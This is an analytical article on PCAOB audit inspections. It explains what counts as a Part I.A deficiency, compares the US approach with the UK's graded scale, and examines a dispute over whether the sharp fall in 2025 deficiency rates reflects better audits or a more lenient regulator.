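Asking the SEC for a review does not suspend these duties. Hamilton (2010), in *SEC Senior Official Advises Audit Firms on When to Seek Interim Commission Review*, reported that John Offenbacher, an official in the SEC's accounting office, warned firms not to use the procedure to delay considering omitted work or newly discovered facts.

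The PCAOB has amended AS 2901, its standard on omitted work, and retitled it *Responding to Engagement Deficiencies After Issuance of the Auditor's Report*. The new version was due to take effect in December 2025, but the board postponed it to 15 December 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

Inspectors may check a sample of a firm's corrective work. If the firm has not done enough, the PCAOB can criticise its quality control system or take disciplinary action. Inspectors can also refer a matter to the board's enforcement division, the SEC or another authority. A finding is not a ruling that the firm broke the law or deserves punishment, because the board has not held a hearing on either question.

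### What stays confidential

The PCAOB identifies each company in Part I.A by a letter and usually gives its industry, unless that would reveal which company it is. Comment forms, drafts and the details of any SEC review also stay confidential. The SEC and the relevant state regulators receive the inspection report and any accompanying letters from the board and the firm.

A finding may be quite old by the time the public sees it. The report on Deloitte is dated 21 May 2026, but the PCAOB did not publish it until 13 August. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests the delay may be related to challenges by other Big Four firms. Most of the audits in the report covered accounts for 2024. Unless Issuer B had changed auditors or had an unusual financial year, Deloitte had probably signed the company's next accounts too.

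Audit committees may be able to learn much more, and sooner. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, notes in the blog that neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor the board's rules prevent an audit firm from discussing confidential findings with its clients' audit committees. A committee could ask for the comment forms, the firm's replies and any findings dropped between the draft and the final report. Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange must also obtain an annual report from their auditor on material issues raised about its audits by government or professional inquiries, and Kramer thinks this includes PCAOB findings. Issuer B's audit committee could therefore find out that the discount report belonged to its own company, though shareholders would see the company identified only as Issuer B.

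## What counts as a deficiency

The PCAOB's finding about Issuer B would stand even if the company's discount report had been completely accurate. Many people would call that deficiency an "audit failure", the same term they would use if an auditor signed off on fraudulent accounts. The term can mean a missing record, missing evidence, a wrong opinion or misstated accounts, and people who argue about inspection results often have different meanings in mind.

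### Four meanings of "audit failure"

A toy wholesaler might report $5 million of stock in its warehouse. Its auditor would have to check whether the toys exist and are worth that much, and she would also give an opinion on the company's internal controls.

Suppose an auditor visits a client's warehouse, counts a well-chosen sample and finds everything in order, but loses the count sheets before she closes the file. The accounts and her opinions are right, and she had good grounds for those opinions, but the file has no record of the count.

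Now suppose she never visits. She accepts the company's own stock list and writes in the file that she relied on it. The record is complete and honest, and her opinion on the accounts is correct because the toys happen to be there, but she has almost no evidence for that opinion.

An auditor can also work carefully and still give a wrong opinion. The wholesaler's rules say that two employees must count the stock separately each month. The auditor watches one count, questions the staff and examines a proper sample of past count sheets, all of which have two signatures. But one supervisor has been forging a colleague's signature for most of the year. Nobody has stolen or miscounted anything, so the accounts are correct. The control still did not work, so the auditor's clean opinion on the controls is wrong. "Reasonable assurance" allows for this, because even a good auditor can be deceived.

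Finally, suppose she discovers that $1 million of the toys are broken. The managers refuse to reduce the stock figure, so she gives an adverse opinion and explains why. Her opinion is right, even though the accounts are misstated. This is unlikely at a US public company, because the SEC requires an unqualified opinion with certain filings, and managers who want to comply have to reduce the figure.

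Real cases often combine several of these problems. An auditor who doesn't visit the warehouse is more likely to miss the broken toys. If she does miss them, she will have given a wrong opinion, without evidence, on misstated accounts.

### Where Part I.A draws the line

In an appendix to their update on the 2024 inspections, PCAOB staff describe Part I.A audits as those in which the work fell short of the standards "to such a degree" that the firm appears not to have had enough evidence for its opinion. That opinion can be on the accounts, the company's controls, or both. Inspectors therefore decide whether the auditor failed to meet a requirement, and then whether the failure was serious enough to leave the opinion unsupported. The staff do not give a percentage or a dollar amount for the second judgement.

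The auditor who relied on the wholesaler's stock list would have a deficiency by this standard if stock made up a large part of the company's assets. The auditor whom the supervisor deceived would not, because she had good evidence for her opinion, even though it was mistaken.

If the auditor did the count but lost the count sheets, the documentation rules would require persuasive other evidence that she had done it, such as dated photographs and an email to her team with the results. With that evidence, the lapse would be a breach of the record-keeping rules, which belongs in Part I.B. The PCAOB's 2025 report on KPMG includes some breaches of this type, involving the retention of audit documentation. Without such evidence, inspectors would have to treat the count as work she never did. Some Part I.A findings may therefore reflect missing records rather than missing work, and nobody outside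 the audit team could know which ones.

PCAOB staff say a Part I.A finding means that the audit opinion, when the firm issued it, "could not be relied upon as providing reasonable assurance". It does not necessarily mean that the accounts are misstated. Inspectors usually can't tell whether they are, because they have no direct access to the company's managers or books, though occasionally the information they do have is enough to suggest a material misstatement. According to the staff, the auditor typically has to do more work to resolve the question.

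The firm that did the deficient audit usually investigates whether its own omission mattered. It is the obvious choice because it knows the company and can ask for documents, but it would also much prefer to find that the accounts were right.

### Classes of failed audit

In 2025 the PCAOB put 20 of the Big Four's 256 inspected audits in Part I.A: three at Deloitte, three at EY, six at PwC and eight at KPMG. It put none of the Deloitte, PwC or KPMG audits in the incorrect-opinion class, which covers only audits where the inspection itself led to a correction.

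The other two classes, for multiple deficiencies and for a single one, are a rough guide to severity. An auditor who did nothing to test a company's largest source of revenue could have a single deficiency, while an auditor with two modest gaps in smaller accounts would have multiple deficiencies. The PCAOB partly makes up for this by generally listing the audits within each class in order of significance, taking into account how important the affected accounts were and how far the work fell short. The order doesn't show how much worse the PCAOB considered one audit than another.

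The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency, so an audit with one deficiency counts the same as an audit with ten. At KPMG, the number of audits in Part I.A fell from 15 of 58 in 2023 to 8 of 64 in 2025, which cut the rate roughly in half. Over the same period, the number of times inspectors cited an auditing standard in Part I.A fell from nearly 80 to 21, or from about five citations per deficient audit to fewer than three. Citations are an imperfect count of deficiencies, but KPMG's deficient audits also seem to have had fewer problems each, an improvement the deficiency rate doesn't capture.

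### One restatement in 312 audits

The audit profession's main objection is that deficiency findings have little to do with whether investors got accurate accounts. The Center for Audit Quality points out that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, and that the number of restatements has been in single digits in other recent years.

The PCAOB reviewed exactly 312 audits at the six largest US firms (256 at the Big Four, 29 at BDO and 27 at Grant Thornton), so the Center's figure apparently leaves out every smaller firm. Inspectors find far more deficiencies at many of those firms. In 2024 the PCAOB staff's estimated deficiency rate was 61% for non-affiliated firms on the three-year inspection cycle, compared with 26% for the six largest.

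Most of the 312 audits also had no Part I.A deficiency, so there was little reason to expect inspecting them to lead to a restatement. A better comparison is between the one restatement and the number of deficient audits. Ho and Flook report deficiency rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, or about ten and nine audits. Adding the 20 at the Big Four gives about 39. One restatement in 39 deficient audits is still low, but it is about eight times as high as one in 312.

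Restatements are also a narrow measure of harm. Two companies, one in connection with KPMG's 2023 inspection and the other with its 2024 inspection, corrected misstatements by adjusting the earlier figures in a later filing. A count of restatements may not include corrections like these, and it is even less suited to audits of internal controls, which accounted for 15 of KPMG's 21 citations in 2025. If an auditor had wrongly approved a company's controls, the usual correction would be a new opinion on the controls, and the accounts might not change.

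Even a perfect count of misstatements would probably be low. In the invented example from earlier, 4 of every 100 sets of accounts reach the auditor with a material misstatement. If 39 auditors signed accounts like these without doing any work, we would expect one or two of the 39 sets to be misstated, so one restatement is about what we might see with no auditing at all. The Center therefore can't use the low number to prove that the missing work was unimportant. The example doesn't prove that the work was important either, because real auditors do a great deal and the true rate of misstatement is unknown.

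The number also depends on whether anyone checks. If the wholesaler's auditor never goes back to count the toys, or counts only the boxes nearest the door, the broken stock stays in the accounts and nobody restates them.

A more basic reply is that an unsupported opinion fails its purpose even when the accounts are right. The auditor has to state in the audit report that it followed the PCAOB's standards, and that those standards required it to obtain reasonable assurance about the accounts. If the auditor did not do the necessary work, that statement is untrue. A surveyor who tells a buyer that a roof is sound without inspecting it may be right, but the buyer has still paid for a survey that did not happen, and the surveyor may do the same at a house where the roof leaks.

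This reply explains convincingly why findings matter, but not how much any particular finding matters. The profession has a good point there, because the deficiency rate does not distinguish an auditor who never tested an account from one who tested nearly all of it and missed a small part.

### When experts disagree about the evidence

Auditors also complain that many findings depend on judgement. The complaint is most plausible for fair values, which are estimates of what an asset would sell for. When an asset rarely trades, someone has to estimate its price from assumptions.

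Suppose a bank owns a private loan that will pay it $10 million a year for ten years. Money due later is worth less today, especially if the borrower might not pay, so the bank discounts each payment. At a discount rate of 8% the loan is worth about $67.1 million, and at 10% it is worth about $61.4 million. The bank chooses 8%. Its auditor finds similar loans with rates between 7% and 11% and accepts the bank's figure as reasonable. An inspector reading the same file might ask why the auditor thought this borrower belonged near the safer end of the range. The two would then be disagreeing about whether the auditor's work was enough, not about what work was done.

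Glover, Taylor and Wu (2019), in *Mind the Gap*, investigated why inspectors kept reporting deficiencies in audits of fair values and other complex estimates even though regulators thought auditors were improving. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed poor work by auditors. Glover and colleagues collected field data from experienced auditors and found that they interpreted the standards and weighed the evidence differently from inspectors, and that the two groups disagreed in several areas about what should count as a deficiency. The researchers concluded that poor auditing was not the only cause of the reported deficiencies.

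The study's main weakness is that it measures the gap as auditors perceive it. Auditors can explain their own reasoning well, but they have an obvious interest in believing that inspectors ask for too much. A 2015 conference paper, *The Gap between Auditing Experts' Performance and Regulatory Expectations*, also relied on the views of audit partners. It attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous standards and suggested that inspection culture might have unintended consequences for audit quality.

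Auditors' bias could also explain the same findings. A 2019 SEC notice about the PCAOB's revised standard on estimates warns that auditors may anchor on the managers' figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. In the loan example, an auditor who starts from 8% and looks for reasons to accept it will probably find some. She would sincerely believe she had enough evidence, and would tell a researcher so. Both explanations could be true of the same audit, and a study of auditors' opinions can't easily separate them.

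KPMG's record suggests that the difference between how auditors and inspectors see fair values can change within two years. In 2023 inspectors reviewed investment securities in 13 KPMG audits and found Part I.A deficiencies in valuation and disclosure in 7 of them. They found deficiencies in 2 of 11 such audits in 2024 and in none of 10 in 2025. Perhaps KPMG gathered better evidence or learned what inspectors wanted to see in the file. But the numbers are small, and inspectors may also have become more lenient or chosen easier cases.

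Many findings have little to do with fair values. Of the 11 audits in Part I.A at Deloitte and KPMG in 2025, only two involved an estimate that the firm had not tested well enough. In six, the firm had not identified and tested any controls that addressed a particular risk. An auditor could still argue that a control she had tested did address the risk, but there is much less room for argument here than over a discount rate.

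### The UK's graded scale

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, gives each inspected audit one of four grades: good, limited improvements required, improvements required, or significant improvements required. It does not classify audit opinions as supported or unsupported.

According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), inspectors reviewed 116 audits in the 2025–26 cycle, mostly of listed companies, banks and insurers. They gave 79% of them one of the top two grades, the same share as the year before. But the number of audits in the worst grade fell from ten to three, a change that the 79% figure alone doesn't show.

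BDO's UK firm had a similar pattern. BDO's *ARAQ (Annual Review of Audit Quality) report* (2026) covers 14 inspected audits, of which seven were good or needed limited improvements, six needed improvements and one needed significant improvements. The share in the top two grades was also 50% the year before, but the number in the worst grade fell from four to one. The FRC noted some improvement but still called the level of recurring findings at BDO "unacceptable".

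The numbers are small, so chance could account for part of the fall. The FRC also changed its selection in 2025–26 by adding a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms, which might have reduced the number of very bad results. But it found no significant difference in quality between the high-risk and lower-risk audits, so the new sample is probably not the main reason for the fall.

Results varied much more between firms than between the two years. At Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, at least 89% of the audits were in the top two grades. Outside the six largest firms the share was 46%, up from 38%, but this was based on only 13 audits and the FRC inspects a different mix of these firms each year.

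The FRC also grades each finding as "key" or as a less significant "other" finding. Inspectors made similar numbers of findings on impairment (whether a company should have reduced the recorded value of an asset) and revenue, 28 and 23, but 11 of the impairment findings were key, compared with four of the revenue findings.

The UK and US percentages are not directly comparable because the FRC grades how much the audit work needs to improve, while the PCAOB decides whether the evidence supported the audit opinion. An audit that the FRC grades as "requires improvements" would not necessarily appear in Part I.A of a PCAOB report.

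### What grading would change

If the PCAOB graded audits by the severity of their deficiencies, investors and audit committees could tell a firm with ten minor failures from a firm with ten severe ones. A firm would also get public credit for turning a terrible audit into a mediocre one, which doesn't improve its deficiency rate today. That might encourage firms to put more effort into their worst audits.

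However, readers might not use all four grades. The FRC's headline figure and BDO's statement both combine the top two, so the public discussion is still largely about whether an audit received one of those two grades.

Grading would also give firms more to dispute. A US firm can already argue that its evidence was sufficient. Four grades would create three boundaries, and the disagreements that Glover and colleagues describe could arise at each one. A firm that admitted a fault could still insist that it needed only "limited" improvements. The PCAOB's present classes are cruder but harder to contest, because it is usually clear whether a company restated its accounts and whether inspectors found more than one deficiency. Firms that can ask the SEC to review a finding would presumably try to challenge a bad grade too, which could delay publication.

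Inspectors might also settle for the milder grade of "limited improvements" to end an argument with a determined firm. But under the present system, their only choice may be to keep a weak finding in Part I.A or remove it, and a milder grade would at least leave the problem on the public record.

The PCAOB could provide some of the same information without grades by publishing the approximate size of the account or transactions that the auditor failed to test. For Issuer B, it could have said whether the discounts amounted to less than 1% of revenue or more than 10%. Readers could then judge how much the gap mattered, and a broad range would be unlikely to reveal which company it was.

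The board is considering changes to its reports, and in 2026 it asked the public what inspection information would be most useful, with comments due by 15 May. George Botic, a board member and former acting chair, also invited views on whether the PCAOB should adopt a formal definition of audit quality as a benchmark, according to Mondaq (2026). Anyone who writes that definition will have to decide how to classify the audit of the toy wholesaler, in which nobody visited the warehouse but all the toys were there.

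## Deficiency rates and the dispute over the 2025 results

In 2025, PCAOB inspectors reviewed parts of 780 public company audits at 143 firms and found a Part I.A deficiency in 23% of them, down from 38% in 2024. The board's staff published these totals in October 2026. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) breaks the results down by type of firm and shows that the rate at the Big Four fell from 20% to 8%. The firms say the drop reflects better audits, but George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, suspects that the regulator has become more lenient.

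### Six years of rates

The PCAOB groups firms by whether they belong to a global network, where they are based, and whether it inspects them every year or every three years. The table combines Jha's figures with those from three earlier PCAOB staff reports: *Staff Update and Preview of 2022 Inspection Observations* (2023), *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024) and the update on 2024. Where the staff later revised a rate, the table gives the revised one.

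| Type of firm | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 29% | 34% | 40% | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (US firms) | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six US global network firms, including the Big Four | 16% | 21% | 30% | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| US non-affiliated, inspected yearly | 35% | 40% | 51% | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| US non-affiliated, inspected every three years | 39% | 53% | 52% | 65% | 53% | 32% |
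| Non-US global network | 34% | 21% | 33% | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US non-affiliated | 57% | 78% | 60% | 81% | 76% | 58% |

Most rates climbed until 2023 and then came down. Audit firms told PCAOB staff that the pandemic had caused much of the climb, because new recruits had started work at home without anyone to learn from. High turnover made this worse. The rate among randomly selected audits also rose, from 19% in 2021 to 26% in 2022 and 39% in 2023, so the climb was not simply a result of inspectors getting better at picking bad audits.

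Both 39% and 38% are cited as the deficiency rate for 2024. The PCAOB staff published 39% as a provisional figure in March 2025, before all the inspection reports were finished, and the final figure is 38%. In the final count, the rate for small US non-affiliated firms fell from 56% to 53% and the rate for foreign members of global networks fell from 26% to 24%. Together these changes amount to roughly eight audits.

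Inspecting fewer of the worst firms explains almost none of the drop in the overall deficiency rate. Inspectors did visit 28 fewer firms in 2025 than in 2024, but if they had reviewed as many audits of each type as in 2024, the 2025 rates for each type would still have produced an overall rate of about 23%.

Changes in the mix of firms inspected within each type are harder to rule out. In 2023, inspectors found about 96% of the audits they reviewed deficient at small non-affiliated firms they had never inspected before. Inspecting fewer of these new firms in a given year would lower the deficiency rate even if no firm's work had improved.

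### The group that fell from 52% to 18%

The steepest fall was at the US non-affiliated firms that audit more than 100 issuers. This group had only eight members in 2023, and its membership keeps changing. According to *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (Ho, 2025), one member, B F Borgers, left after the SEC effectively shut down its public company audit business for fraud, and another firm joined. Marcum's audit practice moved to a different firm in late 2024, and Baker Tilly and Moss Adams merged in June 2025.

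One departure can move the group's rate a lot because the firms' individual rates vary so widely. In 2023 they ranged from 7% to 100%, with a simple average of 49%. Without the worst firm, the average would have been 42%. Without the worst three, it would have been 29%, which is still well above 18%. Departures and mergers could therefore account for some of the fall but probably not most of it, particularly since a merged firm's clients still need an auditor.

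### The six largest firms

The PCAOB publishes separate results for each of the six US global network firms. Most of the counts below come from Ho and from Flook and Ho, and the rest are calculated from the published rates.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
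| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| **Big Four** | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| **All six** | 99 of 287 (34%) | 81 of 312 (26%) | 39 of 312 (13%) |

The Big Four had 30 fewer deficient audits in 2025 than in 2024, and half of that drop was at EY, which had the highest deficiency rate of the four in 2022, at 46%. Without EY, the combined rate still fell by almost half, from 32 deficient audits out of 191 to 17 out of 192.

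PwC's 9% deficiency rate looks less remarkable over a longer period, because the firm only returned to its 2022 rate. BDO's rate has fallen substantially and fairly steadily, though a third of its inspected audits were still deficient.

### Brokers, Canada and the rest of the world

The 23% excludes audits of brokers and dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The PCAOB inspects their auditors under a separate programme. In 2025 inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected, down from more than 75% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 103 audits at 61 firms.

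Findings fell in brokerage audits too, although Accounting Today reports that the gains were mostly at the largest firms. The 66% is not a Part I.A rate, so it can't show that brokerage audits are about three times as bad as audits of public companies. The brokerage inspection programme has been temporary since it began in 2011, and in November 2026 the PCAOB proposed making it permanent.

The Canadian Public Accountability Board reported "significant findings" in 23% of the 120 audit files it inspected in 2025 (CPAB, 2026). The match with the American 23% is a coincidence, because each regulator decides for itself which audits to inspect and which problems are serious enough to count. The trend is more informative. Canada's rate fell from 34% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and then barely changed, while the American rate fell in both years.

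The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members about their inspections of firms in the six largest global networks. In the 2025 survey, 35% of inspected audits had at least one finding, up from 34% the year before and 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026). The figure combines results from many national regulators, including the PCAOB, and their thresholds for a finding may differ. Even so, the networks' results worsened internationally while their American firms had some of their best inspections in years.

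### Why Kramer doubts the Big Four's results

Kramer set out his doubts on CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, before the staff published the results for all types of firm. His first argument is that the Big Four's deficiency rate fell more than the trend implied. The rate was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. A straight line through the first three years points to 17% for 2025, and a line through 2023 and 2024 points to 14%. He would have expected improvement to slow down as the rate got closer to zero.

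He could have accepted a smaller improvement, but he finds it hard to believe that four competing firms transformed their audits in the same year and that the PCAOB said nothing about how they did it. The board had issued a press release and a staff analysis on the day the 2024 results came out.

One firm's deficiency rate can fall sharply in a year. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 18 of 60 PwC audits (30%) in 2019 and in only one of 52 (2%) in 2020, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB releases inspection results for six major firms*. That fall was steeper than EY's, but PwC's rate had risen to 18% by 2023. The precedent makes EY's result easier to believe, but it gives less reason to believe the simultaneous fall at all four firms.

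### How unlikely was the fall?

Kramer puts the odds that chance alone produced EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000, and the odds for the Big Four together at 1 in 14,000. He had the AI model Claude do the calculations and checked them himself.

The counts in the table are enough to recalculate Kramer's probabilities. Over the two years inspectors reviewed 511 Big Four audits and found 70 deficient. If the year made no difference and the deficient audits were spread at random, 20 or fewer would fall among the 256 audits for 2025 about once in 13,500 times, close to Kramer's figure. For EY, which had 21 deficient audits out of 128, three or fewer would fall in 2025 about once in 3,600 times. Kramer's 1 in 6,000 is close to what a common approximation gives, but the approximation is less accurate with so few deficient audits.

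These probabilities count only falls. If a rise of the same size would have been equally surprising, they double to about 1 in 6,800 for the Big Four and 1 in 1,800 for EY. EY also gets attention because it had the biggest drop of the four firms. The chance that at least one of four firms would have a drop that unlikely is roughly four times the chance for a firm named in advance.

The card game also assumes that audits fail independently of one another, which may not be true. If a firm gives all its teams a poor template for testing controls, many audits can fail for the same reason, and they can all pass the next year once the firm fixes the template. Large swings in the deficiency rate would then be more common than in the card game. Even with a reasonable adjustment for this, luck is not a good explanation for the whole fall.

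Both sides think the Big Four's rate fell between 2024 and 2025, and hardly anyone in this dispute attributes the drop to luck. The odds only test whether the rate stayed the same. Kramer's more interesting claim is that it fell too far to fit the trend, and the numerical evidence for this is much weaker.

If the true rate in 2025 had been exactly 14%, as his steeper line predicts, inspectors would have found 20 or fewer deficient audits about one time in 600. But that line rests on two samples, and chance could easily have moved either one a few points up or down. Allowing for chance in all three years, a result this far below the line would occur about one time in six. For the flatter line, which starts in 2022, it would occur about one time in 75, assuming that inspectors reviewed about as many Big Four audits in 2022 as in 2023. The 2025 result is therefore surprising under the longer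 trend but not under the shorter one, and the data don't establish which trend is the better guide.

Even a deficiency rate of 1 in 75 could reflect a change in the audits, the clients that inspectors chose, the inspectors' standards or what happened to their findings afterwards.

### The dates on the reports

Kramer's other clue is the dates on the reports. All four reports on the 2024 inspections were dated 26 February 2025, and the board published them together about a month later. The board also published the reports on the 2025 inspections together, on 13 August 2026, but had dated them 21 May for Deloitte and KPMG, 12 June for PwC and 22 July for EY.

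New board members were ready to approve two reports in May but took until July over another, so the time they needed to learn the job doesn't explain the delay. Kramer thinks it more likely that some firms objected to their draft reports and persuaded the board to remove findings. If a firm had appealed to the SEC instead, a report with blacked-out findings would normally have appeared in the meantime, and none did. This suggests that any objections went to the board, unless the SEC departed from its usual practice.

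EY's report was the last and showed the largest improvement. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and his chief of staff both used to work at EY, and so did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on firms' appeals. Kramer asks whether they stayed out of any decision about their old firm, though he doesn't accuse them of helping it. The question is fair, and neither regulator had answered it publicly when he wrote.

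The dates fit the other firms less well. PwC's report was second to last, yet it had the smallest drop in deficient audits, from ten to six. The part of PwC's response that the board withheld suggests that the firm won a change to the report, though possibly only the correction of a wrong figure. Deloitte's report was one of the first, and its rate fell by about two thirds. Kramer acknowledges that Deloitte and KPMG may also have objected but raised easier points. If early and late reports can both be signs of successful objections, we can't learn much from the dates.

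Another difficulty is the number of audits the board would have had to clear. A rate of 14% would have meant about 36 deficient Big Four audits instead of 20, so the board would have had to clear about 16. To get from 17% to 8%, it would have had to clear about 24. In the 2024 inspections, the staff's provisional count differed from the final one by only about eight audits out of roughly 800. The comparison is imperfect because the Big Four's 2024 results were already final when the staff made the provisional count, but it suggests that the board would have had to clear an unusually large number of audits to account for the whole gap.

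### A weaker regulator

The pressure on the PCAOB is much better documented than any interference with its findings. Chair Erica Williams lost her post in July 2025, and board member George Botic became acting chair on 23 July. In August the SEC was seeking applicants for all five board seats, McGowan (2025) reports in *Audit Insider*. Board member Christina Ho, whose term had run out in October, chose not to reapply and announced that she would leave by the end of January 2026 (Center for Audit Quality, 2025). Logothetis took over as chairman on 10 February, and Mark Calabria and Steven Laughton, a former senior PCAOB staff member, joined the same month. A fourth new member, Hauptman, arrived in August, after the board had approved the Big Four reports. Only Botic remained from the old board.

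The SEC's cuts to the board's budget and staff may not be over. Kramer cites a *Financial Times* headline from May 2026 about the PCAOB weighing "deep cuts". He adds that the reductions so far have been less sweeping than at some other agencies.

The change is clear in the PCAOB's disciplinary work. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) reports that the PCAOB finalised 28 cases over audits in 2025 before Williams left and five under Botic. More than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties for such cases came under Williams. A regulator waiting for new leaders might postpone big cases without becoming more lenient. But inspectors could also see their budget shrinking and their board being replaced, and it would be surprising if this had no effect on them.

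In the memo of 29 July 2026 on contesting findings, King & Spalding told firms that there had "never been a better time" to challenge them successfully, and that the climate was especially favourable for disputing findings from "the old inspection paradigm". A law firm that represents auditors has an obvious reason to encourage challenges. The memo is also dated a week after the last of the Big Four reports, so it can't have prompted the objections that Kramer suspects. But it is still good evidence of what well-informed people on the firms' side believed about the new regulators.

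### The firms' explanation

The Center for Audit Quality says the lower rates indicate that firms are fixing problems found in earlier inspections. EY credits its $1 billion investment, and Deloitte credits what it calls a "human-led, AI-powered approach". Firms with good results would be expected to make such claims, and EY's doesn't show that the investment caused the improvement.

Better evidence comes from before the change of board. In their August 2024 report on the 2023 inspections, the PCAOB's staff noted that deficiencies at some of the Big Four had become more isolated. In earlier years they had often found the same problem in several of a firm's audits, which suggests a fault in how the firm runs its audits. The staff hoped the change would lead to fewer deficient audits. Deficiency rates fell in 2024, when Williams still led the board and nobody was accusing it of leniency.

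The staff also named specific changes at the larger firms, which had required teams to work together on site for part of the week, given junior staff more training, put more people in the national offices that advise on difficult audits, and tightened supervision. The firms made many of these changes in 2023, in time to affect the audits that inspectors reviewed in 2024. The benefits plausibly kept growing as the better-trained juniors gained experience.

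By September 2025 Botic could say "with certainty" that he expected the largest firms' rates to fall again, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Logothetis arrived five months later, so the new board cannot be responsible for all of the fall. Botic said it was too early to tell how large the improvement would be, so the new board may have added to it. He was also running a PCAOB that had just lost its chair and narrowly escaped abolition.

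Logothetis hasn't claimed to know why the 2025 results were the best in years. When the PCAOB published them in full in October, he said the board was "working to identify the factors that produced these results". This partly answers Kramer's complaint that the PCAOB had been silent.

### Which explanation fits the other firms?

The October figures, which Kramer did not have, weaken the simplest version of his account, in which the board protected only the largest and most influential firms. Most of the fall came from outside the Big Four. Inspectors found about 125 fewer deficient audits across all firms in 2025 than in 2024, and the Big Four account for only 30 of that reduction. The deficiency rate at small US non-affiliated firms fell by about two fifths, and the non-affiliated firms inspected every year had a larger proportional fall than the Big Four. There is little apparent reason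 for anyone at the SEC to have intervened for a small firm with a handful of clients.

General leniency among inspectors would explain a fall in deficiency rates at firms of every size. It doesn't easily explain why the rate rose from 24% to 26% at foreign members of the global networks, which the PCAOB also inspects, under the same board and with the same budget problems. Because the PCAOB inspects these firms only every three years, most of those inspected in 2025 were not inspected in 2024, and a worse set of firms could have hidden some leniency. But that leniency would have to be modest or, for some reason, limited to inspections of U.S. firms.

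The same 26% casts doubt on the firms' explanation that new technology transformed their American audits. Members of a global network share a brand and often some of their methods and software, so some benefit should have reached the affiliates abroad, though perhaps a year or two later. The rising rate in the IFIAR survey raises the same doubt. The billion dollars spent at EY also can't explain what happened at small American firms, which have far less money.

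Recovery from the pandemic explains more of the pattern than either of these. It would have affected American firms of every size, and it fits both the earlier fall in Canada and the initial rise in rates. It can't easily explain why the Big Four's rate fell to 8%, below the 12% of 2020, when inspectors mostly reviewed audits of 2019 accounts. But as Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* points out, the Big Four's rates had been drifting down through the 2010s, so perhaps 12% was never the lowest they could reach. The pandemic was also worldwide, so recovery from it doesn't explain the IFIAR figures either.

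The 2025 results probably have several causes. Audits at American firms probably improved as staff returned to the office and gained experience, and the improvement had begun before the PCAOB's troubles. A more hesitant regulator may then have dropped some borderline findings. This could have happened at any stage, from an inspector deciding not to write a comment form to a board member accepting a firm's reply. Successful objections may have helped a few large firms a little more, and EY is the most obvious candidate. The published rates can't show how much each cause contributed.

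The PCAOB could test one part of this without naming any company. It knows how many Big Four audits received comment forms each year, and in its preview of the 2022 results it reported that the share of audits with at least one comment form had risen for a third year. If comment forms fell in 2025 about as sharply as Part I.A findings did, the board can't have produced the fall by striking out findings at the end. If they hardly fell at all, Kramer's suspicion would look much stronger. The count would not include problems that an inspector saw but decided were no longer worth writing down.

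## Estimating a firm's true deficiency rate from inspected audits

PCAOB inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 28% of the EY audits they reviewed in 2024. The rate across all of EY's audits that year may have been quite different, because inspectors mostly chose audits they considered risky, read only parts of each one, and may have missed some deficiencies or reported some that another expert would have rejected. Simple arithmetic can correct for the choice of audits if the necessary data are available, but it is harder to correct for partial reviews and inspectors' errors.

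### Weighting each group by its size

Suppose an audit firm has 700 clients, and inspectors consider 150 of them high-risk. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) They inspect 50 of the high-risk audits and find 10 deficient. They also draw 14 audits at random from the other 550 and find one deficient. The published deficiency rate would be 11 out of 64, or 17%.

High-risk audits make up 78% of the inspected audits but only 21% of the firm's audits, so they count for far too much in the 17% deficiency rate among inspected audits. We can correct this by estimating the number of deficient audits in each group. Inspectors found that 20% of the high-risk audits were deficient, which suggests about 30 among all 150. They found one deficient audit in 14 among the rest, which suggests about 39 among all 550. The estimated total is 69 out of 700, or about 10%.

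In general, for a firm with two groups of clients:

firm-wide rate = (N₁ ÷ N) × p₁ + (N₂ ÷ N) × p₂

N is the number of audits the firm did, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of audits in its two groups, and p₁ and p₂ are the deficiency rates inspectors found in those groups. We add a term for each additional group. Statisticians call this a stratified estimator.

The formula assumes that the inspected audits in each group are typical of that group. Random selection ensures this for the 550 ordinary clients, apart from sampling error. The assumption is more doubtful for the high-risk clients, because inspectors may have picked the 50 that worried them most. If the other 100 were no worse than ordinary clients, the firm-wide rate would be about 8%.

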